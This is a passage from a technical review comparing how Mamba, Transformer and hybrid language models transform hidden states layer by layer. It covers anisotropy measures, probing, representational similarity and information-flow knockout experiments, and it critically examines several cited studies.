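A state probe can improve without using updates. Reading LN2 at 60% of the model's depth raised average accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over reading the last layer's hidden state. Reading the ordinary hidden state at that same depth raised it by only about 0.5 points, so most of the gain came from choosing a different vector within the layer.

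Part of that gain may come from normalisation rather than extra information. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors over all tokens in a text. Without normalisation, a few tokens with very long hidden states can dominate this average. The probes were also trained on only 8 to 16 examples per label, with a penalty on large weights, so the scale of each entry could affect what they learned.

The same choices could matter for SAPLMA. A stronger state baseline would use normalised states, average over the answer's tokens and combine all the layers. The ICR Probe leads SAPLMA by only 0.025 on average, so such a baseline might match it.

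## Layer-by-layer change in Mamba, Transformer and hybrid models

Attention and state-space components move information between tokens in different ways, so they might also change hidden states differently from layer to layer. The clearest known difference is that much of the variance in hidden states lies along a single direction in Transformers but is spread more evenly in Mamba models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that one hybrid model alternates between these patterns depending on the type of layer. There is less evidence that the architectures change individual tokens differently, partly because most comparisons measure hidden states rather than the updates to them.

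### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba block does the work that a Transformer layer divides between attention and the MLP. It first projects the token's hidden state into two vectors. The first passes through a short convolution, which usually blends each entry with the same entry at the three preceding tokens, and then through a nonlinear function. The result is u_t, the input to the state-space component, whose output is y_t. The second vector passes through its own nonlinear function and becomes a gate, z_t. The block multiplies y_t by z_t entry by entry (written ∘) and projects the product back to the width of the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation, the layer update at token t is

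h_(l+1) − h_l = W_out (y_t ∘ z_t)

The gate depends only on the current token's hidden state, so it can suppress or pass on what the state-space component has retained from earlier tokens.

How long the component retains a token depends on the coefficients A_t. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) write each coefficient as a fixed decay factor raised to a power that depends on the current token. A state entry that keeps 99% of its value at each step has 37% left after 100 tokens, while one that keeps 50% has less than 0.1% left after ten.

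The convolution's importance varies by task. In *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, Jiang (2026) trained small Mamba models with and without it on sequences of 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 120. Without the convolution, accuracy was 12.6 percentage points lower for combining rearrangements of three objects and 6.8 points lower for tracking whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The difference was not statistically significant for counting open brackets.

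Mamba and Transformer layers both add to the residual stream, so researchers can compare them there. But a Mamba layer has no separate MLP, so Mamba models usually have about twice as many layers as Transformers of the same size. Mamba 1.4B has 48, while Pythia 1.4B, a Transformer, has 24. Researchers therefore match layers by their fraction of the total depth. Even so, if two Mamba layers together change a token's representation as much as one Transformer layer does, each Mamba layer will appear to change it less.

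The comparison also omits the recurrent state s_t, and this matters most for what a later token can retrieve. Attention reads vectors computed from each earlier token's hidden state, so information still in the residual stream at an earlier token remains accessible. A Mamba layer has only the fixed-size summary s_t, plus the few tokens covered by the convolution. A probe might therefore find a fact at the token where it appeared even though the Mamba layer can no longer retrieve it 1,000 tokens later.

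### How closely the models match

Differences between two models may come from their size, training data or tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The best comparisons keep all three the same. The Pythia and Mamba families make this possible because they share a tokenizer and both learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, used models from both families, along with GPT-Neo, another Transformer trained on the Pile. The main comparisons are:

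| Study | Models | Same size? | Same data? | Same tokenizer? | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Pythia 1.4B; Mamba 1.4B | Yes | Yes | Yes | States |
| Hoang and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B, Pythia 2.8B; Mamba 2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B | Nearly | Yes | Except GPT-Neo | Mostly states |
| Jiang | Four-layer Transformer and Mamba models | Yes | Yes | Yes | States |
| Endy and colleagues | GPT-2; several Mamba models | Varies | No | No | Contributions between tokens |

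Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also compared Falcon 7B with FalconMamba 7B and tested the hybrid Jamba2, which has no matched Transformer or Mamba counterpart. Yoo measured whole updates in both architectures, but the correlations between fitting error and output change did not differ consistently between them.

### Three measures of how variance is spread

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used three measures of anisotropy, the concentration of variance in a few directions. Each is computed from a matrix X whose rows are hidden states from the same layer, taken from many texts.

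The first is the share of total variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which hidden states vary most. If λ_1, λ_2, … are the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest, the share is λ_1 / Σλ_i.

The second, RankMe, estimates how many directions the hidden states use. It divides each singular value of X by the sum of all the singular values to get proportions p_i, then computes the entropy −Σ p_i ln p_i. The exponential of this entropy can be read as an effective number of directions. If X is centred, its singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances.

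IsoScore measures how far the covariance of the hidden states is from having equal variance in every direction. For hidden states with d entries, the standard formula simplifies to

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1), where k = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

It is 1 when the variance is spread equally and 0 when it all lies along one direction. In four dimensions, the three measures behave as follows:

| Variances | PC1 share | RankMe | IsoScore |
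|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 75% | 3.46 | 0.24 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 97% | 2.21 | 0.02 |

RankMe falls more slowly than IsoScore because square roots reduce the influence of the largest variance.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz computed these measures on about 500,000 hidden states from 1,500 educational web texts. Mamba models had a higher RankMe than Transformers of the same size in all but the final layers. Transformers had much lower IsoScores and higher PC1 shares, whatever their size. The results for Pythia 1.4B and Mamba 1.4B barely changed across five different samples of text. Machina and Mercer had earlier found Pythia less anisotropic than other Transformers, so comparing Pythia with Mamba, the best-matched pair, may understate the usual gap between Transformers and Mamba models.

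However, a small number of unusual tokens could produce a dominant direction. The first tokens of 1,500 texts make up 0.3% of 500,000 hidden states. If they were 50 times as long as the others and all pointed the same way, they would account for about 88% of the variance. Many Transformers give the first token extremely large values in a few entries. Repeating the measurements without first tokens would show whether the difference between architectures applies to ordinary tokens.

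### Attention and Mamba layers in Jamba2

A hybrid model offers a better test of whether attention causes the concentration, because its attention and Mamba layers share training data, a tokenizer and a residual stream. In Jamba2, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that RankMe fell and the PC1 share rose after each attention layer, and that both changes gradually reversed over the following Mamba layers. They conclude that attention is the main cause of the concentration, in line with earlier work by Godey and colleagues.

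The text describing the figure states that IsoScore also increases after attention layers, which would contradict this conclusion because it would mean that the variance becomes more even. IsoScore and the PC1 share can rise together only if the variance outside the first component becomes much more even, and the fall in RankMe makes that unlikely. "Increase" is therefore probably a mistake for "decrease". The figure's caption doesn't settle the question because it mentions only the first principal component. RankMe and the PC1 share support the conclusion better than IsoScore does.

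The pattern also doesn't show how Mamba layers reverse the concentration. They might remove the dominant component from the residual stream or add variance in other directions. For example, if the variances after an attention layer are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the PC1 share is 75%. If Mamba layers then add independent updates that raise each of the three smaller variances to 2, the share falls to 60%, although the dominant component hasn't changed. One could distinguish these possibilities by projecting each layer's update onto the dominant direction and checking whether it opposes the component already there.

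Measuring the attention and MLP updates separately would also help, because comparing the states before and after a whole Transformer layer can't show which of the two increased the concentration. Jamba2 is also only one hybrid, and the strength of the effect could depend on the proportion or placement of its attention layers.

### Similar information despite different shapes

Models that spread variance differently don't necessarily store different amounts of information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this by training a small network at each layer to compress a hidden state to r numbers and reconstruct it. They replaced one token's hidden state with its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Stronger compression harmed Pythia and Mamba similarly, except in Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive.

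With that layer left out, the two models' KL curves across depth had a correlation of 0.86 for r = 64 and 0.91 for r = 512. The concordance coefficient, which also accounts for differences in level, rose from 0.64 to 0.83. The models are therefore more alike in which layers are sensitive than in how sensitive those layers are.

Facts also take up a similar number of dimensions in both architectures. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Wikipedia sentences that state a relation, such as a person's occupation or a place's continent. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the answer from the hidden state at its last token. They limited the probe's rank by writing its matrix as W = AB, where A reduces the hidden state to r numbers and B turns those into a score for each possible answer. Accuracy at a given r was similar in Transformers and Mamba models, and it fell by similar amounts when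 they removed the directions of greatest variance. The dominant direction in Transformers therefore doesn't seem to carry an unusually large share of this information.

They also compared the arrangement of hidden states in the two models. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes centred hidden states X and Y for the same tokens and computes

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. A high score can come from agreement along one high-variance direction. Suppose that two models each have two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 9 and 1. If only the first direction matches between the models, CKA is 0.99. Whitening rescales every direction to have the same variance, which lowers the score to 0.50.

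Ben-Artzy and Schwartz whitened the hidden states using their covariance over general text, then applied CKA to each factual relation separately. The models were much more similar within a relation than over general text. Without whitening, the average CKA score at the best-matching layers was 0.78 for relations and 0.52 for general text, so whitening doesn't explain the difference.

For their last comparison, they took 10,000 tokens, found each token's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model, and counted how many neighbours the two models shared. Six shared neighbours give a score of 0.6, while unrelated sets would score about 0.001. The overlap between Pythia and Mamba was high at matching depths, and the neighbours changed across layers in much the same way in both models. This is the closest the study comes to showing that the architectures transform hidden states similarly.

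Part of the agreement may come from word identity alone. If a word occurs 11 times in the sample and both models place its occurrences nearest to each other, each occurrence has the same ten neighbours in both models. Some relations, such as continents, also have few possible answers, so word identity could raise their CKA scores too. Comparing occurrences of a single word in different contexts would be a stricter test. Some global linear transformations can also change the overlap measure, although Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe it as unaffected by them. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosine neighbours, but stretching some directions more than others can change them.

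Pythia's local neighbourhoods already matched those of the finished Mamba model after 5,000 steps, about 4% of Pythia's training. Its IsoScore and PC1 share stabilised later, after about 25% of training.

### When tokens become alike

Attention may also make different tokens' hidden states more alike. Hoang and colleagues measured this at each layer by averaging the cosine similarity between hidden states over all pairs of tokens in a text. With 2,000-token inputs, the average stayed around 0.9 in GPT-Neo and 0.7 in Pythia for most of the depth, then fell to about 0.3 near the end. It was around 0.3 in Mamba-2 2.7B and 0.1 in Mamba 2.8B. In Mamba 2.8B, it began to rise around layer 40 and reached 0.7 at the last of the 64 layers.

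Hoang and colleagues conclude that Transformers make tokens more alike in early layers and restore their differences in late layers, while state-space models do the reverse. The late increase in similarity is clear in only one of the two large Mamba models, but it fits Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's finding that Mamba's advantage in RankMe disappears in the final layers.

A component shared by all hidden states raises their average cosine, so tokens can still differ when the average cosine is high. This component has no variance, so it doesn't affect the PC1 share.

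To separate the effects of architecture and training, Hoang and colleagues repeated the measurement with random weights. The average cosine was still between 0.75 and 1 in GPT-Neo, but only between 0 and 0.25 in Mamba-2. They conclude that similarity between tokens comes from the architecture in Transformers and from training in state-space models, although they report this comparison for only one model of each type. One likely reason is that attention with random weights averages over earlier tokens almost equally, so the averages for the 1,000th and 1,001st tokens differ very little. A state-space component gives more weight to recent tokens, so its output can change faster from one token to the next.

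### Changes between successive layers

Hoang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each token's representations at successive layers. It was mostly between 0.9 and 1 in the two Transformers and fell to 0.7 at the last layer. In Mamba-2, it stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 until layer 51 and then rose to 0.8. In Mamba 2.8B, it started at 0.3, fell to zero or below at two middle layers, and ended around 0.6. These values suggest that Mamba layers change the direction of a token's hidden state far more than Transformer layers do.

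The Mamba cosines are surprisingly low for a residual stream. If each update were perpendicular to the current state, the update would have to be 3.2 times as long as the state to give a cosine of 0.3, and ten such layers would make the state about 170,000 times longer. If the state's length stayed constant instead, each layer would have to erase 70% of the state along its current direction. The Mamba models also have about twice as many layers as the Transformers, so one would expect each layer to make a smaller change.

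Hoang and colleagues may have measured a different vector in Mamba than in Transformers. As Jiang warns, Mamba blocks return their own output and the residual stream as separate values. If Hoang and colleagues recorded the block outputs, they compared successive updates in Mamba but successive hidden states in Transformers. Successive updates can easily be nearly perpendicular even when the hidden state barely changes direction. They don't specify in the main text which vector they used, so this is only a possibility. One could check by adding the block outputs to the initial hidden state and comparing the sum with the recorded vectors.

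Two further measures summarise a token's whole path through the layers. Smoothness is the average absolute value, over entries, tokens and layers, of

h_(l+1) − (h_l + h_(l+2)) / 2

This is half the difference between two successive updates, so smoothness concerns updates even though its formula uses states. Stability is the standard deviation of each entry across layers, averaged over entries and tokens. Lower values mean less change on both measures. If every layer adds the same vector, smoothness is zero because the updates don't vary, but stability is above zero because the state keeps moving. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, the results were:

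| Model | Smoothness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.98 | 3.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 1.93 | 3.28 |

The Transformers fall between the two Mamba models on smoothness, and Mamba-2 has nearly three times Pythia's stability value. Hoang and colleagues therefore conclude that these measures depend on a model's particular design, not on whether it is a Transformer or a state-space model. Both measures also depend on scale, so dividing by the typical length of each model's hidden states would make the models more comparable.

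Their theoretical analysis nevertheless predicts that Mamba is more stable. For a single layer, they take squared stability to be proportional to the squared length of the update. They treat the tokens as independent random vectors, omit normalisation, replace the nonlinear functions with x/2, and assume that the recurrence shrinks its state at every step. They also assume limits on the size of Mamba's matrices, and from these assumptions they derive a smaller expected update for Mamba than for a Transformer.

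This order can't hold for every choice of weights. A Transformer layer whose weights are all zero makes no update, so no Mamba layer can make a smaller one. The prediction must then depend on how large the weights are in real models, and the measured values for Mamba-2 and Pythia contradict it. It also conflicts with the low cosines reported for Mamba, since a small update can't change a hidden state's direction much.

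### Reading answers from the middle layers

Hidden states can become more alike, or change direction sharply, without losing the information a task needs. Hoang and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on the last token of each input for two tasks: identifying which of several documents answered a question, and finding the value paired with a random key.

In both architectures, probes were most accurate before the last layer. Accuracy peaked around layer 10 of 32 in the Transformers, between layers 4 and 14 of 64 in Mamba-2, and at layer 28 or later in Mamba 2.8B. As a fraction of depth, the peaks in the two Mamba models are further from each other than either is from the Transformers' peak. *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) had already reported that middle layers often give better features than the last layer in both kinds of model.

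Hoang and colleagues also claim that accuracy falls less between the peak and the last layer in state-space models than in Transformers. With 2,000 tokens, it fell by 25.3 percentage points in GPT-Neo, 20.6 in Mamba-2 and 14.0 in Mamba 2.8B. But it fell less in Pythia, a Transformer, than in Mamba-2, so the claim doesn't hold for every pair of models. The paper's text reports smaller maximum drops in accuracy for the two Mamba models than its table of results does.

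These probes read only the last token, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the information has disappeared from the other tokens or from Mamba's recurrent state.

### The task also determines the depth

Jiang trained four-layer models from scratch, which allows a closer comparison of where an answer becomes readable. The Transformer and Mamba models each had about 830,000 parameters and received the same inputs. The Parity task required them to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and the permutation task required them to combine successive rearrangements of three objects. In the bracket task, known as Dyck-2, they had to track how many brackets of two types were open, up to a depth of ten.

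These tasks have 2, 6 and 11 possible answers, so Jiang adjusted probe accuracy for guessing. If a is the accuracy and c the accuracy expected by chance, the adjusted score is (a − c) / (1 − c). The averages over four training runs were:

| Task | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
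| Permutations | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Brackets | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results differ much more between tasks than between architectures. The averages only partly support Jiang's original interpretation of a reversal, in which Mamba makes Parity and permutations readable suddenly at the end while the Transformer does so gradually, with the opposite pattern for brackets. On permutations, the two architectures have nearly the same profile, and the Transformer is slightly behind Mamba at layer 3. On Parity, the Transformer's layer 3 score ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across the four runs.

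In larger models, too, bracket depth was readable earlier in Transformers than in Mamba. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M to track bracket depth in Python code. Pythia came within one percentage point of its best probe accuracy 55% of the way through its layers, and Mamba 83% of the way. In 1.4-billion-parameter versions that Jiang did not fine-tune, probe accuracy for bracket depth peaked at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia and layer 24 of 49 in Mamba, where the 49 includes the input embedding. Probes for Parity and permutations were close to chance in those models, so they couldn't test the other half of the claim.

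In another experiment, Jiang used the same bracket sequences but trained some models to predict the type of the most recent open bracket and others to predict the depth. Jiang probed all of them for the bracket type at the same positions, on examples where chance was 50%. After layer 3, accuracy was 96% in Transformers trained on type and 54% in those trained on depth. For Mamba, it was 80% and 50%. The training target can therefore determine whether a property is readable before the last layer, even when the architecture and inputs don't change. This contrast did not reappear in the models with 1.4 billion parameters.

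No simple rule yet predicts the depth at which an answer becomes readable. Jiang first proposed that this depth depends on whether a task updates a running state or tracks a stack of nested items. In a later version of the paper, Jiang wrote down predictions for three more tasks before training the models. None came true for both architectures, and Jiang dropped the proposal.

Small hybrids were also hard to predict. In four-layer models that mixed attention and Mamba blocks, readability at an intermediate layer depended on whether the top block was attention or Mamba. The effect recurred in new training runs but did not appear in six-layer models. Models with the same number of attention blocks varied widely depending on where those blocks were, so the number of blocks didn't explain the results.

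The later version also corrects a comparison of causal effects. Jiang had removed the direction a probe reads from each layer's hidden state and measured the drop in accuracy on the bracket task. In the first version, this never lowered the fine-tuned Mamba's accuracy by more than about 5 percentage points, which suggested that no single direction was important. But the probe and the intervention had used different vectors. When both used the residual stream, removing one direction at 83% of Mamba's depth eliminated 46% of its accuracy above chance. The largest effect in Pythia was 30%, at 64% of its depth. Both figures have standard deviations of about 20 points over four runs, which is too much variation to conclude that Mamba is more sensitive.

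Probes read bracket depth most accurately in the last layer of both models, but removing the probe's direction there hurt the model's accuracy less than in earlier layers. In Mamba's last layer, the removal eliminated only 0.7% of the model's above-chance accuracy, even though the probe was 99% accurate.

### Blocking information between tokens

Probes at one token can't show when information arrived from another. To study this, Endy and colleagues changed part of the layer update directly, blocking the connection between chosen tokens over nine consecutive layers. In a Transformer, they set the relevant attention weights to zero. In Mamba, they expanded the recurrence into contributions from earlier tokens, as described for the ICR score, and set the contribution from token j to token t to zero.

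The experiment used 672 factual prompts that every model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the flow of information from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in the later middle layers markedly lowered the probability of the correct answer in GPT-2, Mamba, Mamba-2 and FalconMamba. The Transformer and Mamba architectures therefore seem to transfer information about the subject at a similar relative depth.

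GPT-2 relied most on the words that express the relation ("is owned by") in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models relied on them most in later layers. GPT-2 also depended strongly on the first token, but the Mamba models didn't. This fits the possibility that first tokens contribute to the dominant direction in Transformers. Endy and colleagues found patterns similar to GPT-2's in Llama 3 and Mistral, but none of these Transformers was trained on the same data as the Mamba models. Repeating the test on Pythia would help separate the effects of data and architecture.

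The change in probability after blocking a connection doesn't always measure how much useful information the connection carried. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from contributing to its own state-space output in the final nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1 in Mamba and FalconMamba. They don't explain this result.

The intervention also leaves the short convolution intact. The convolution usually reaches back three tokens per layer, so information can travel up to 27 tokens over nine layers without using the blocked connection. Endy and colleagues' results may therefore understate the importance of nearby tokens, including those that express the relation.

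In a further test, they blocked only some entries of the vectors that carry information from the subject to the last token. Blocking the third of the entries with the slowest decay had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the third with the fastest decay had little or no effect. So the subject influences the answer mainly through the parts of the state-space component that retain information longest.
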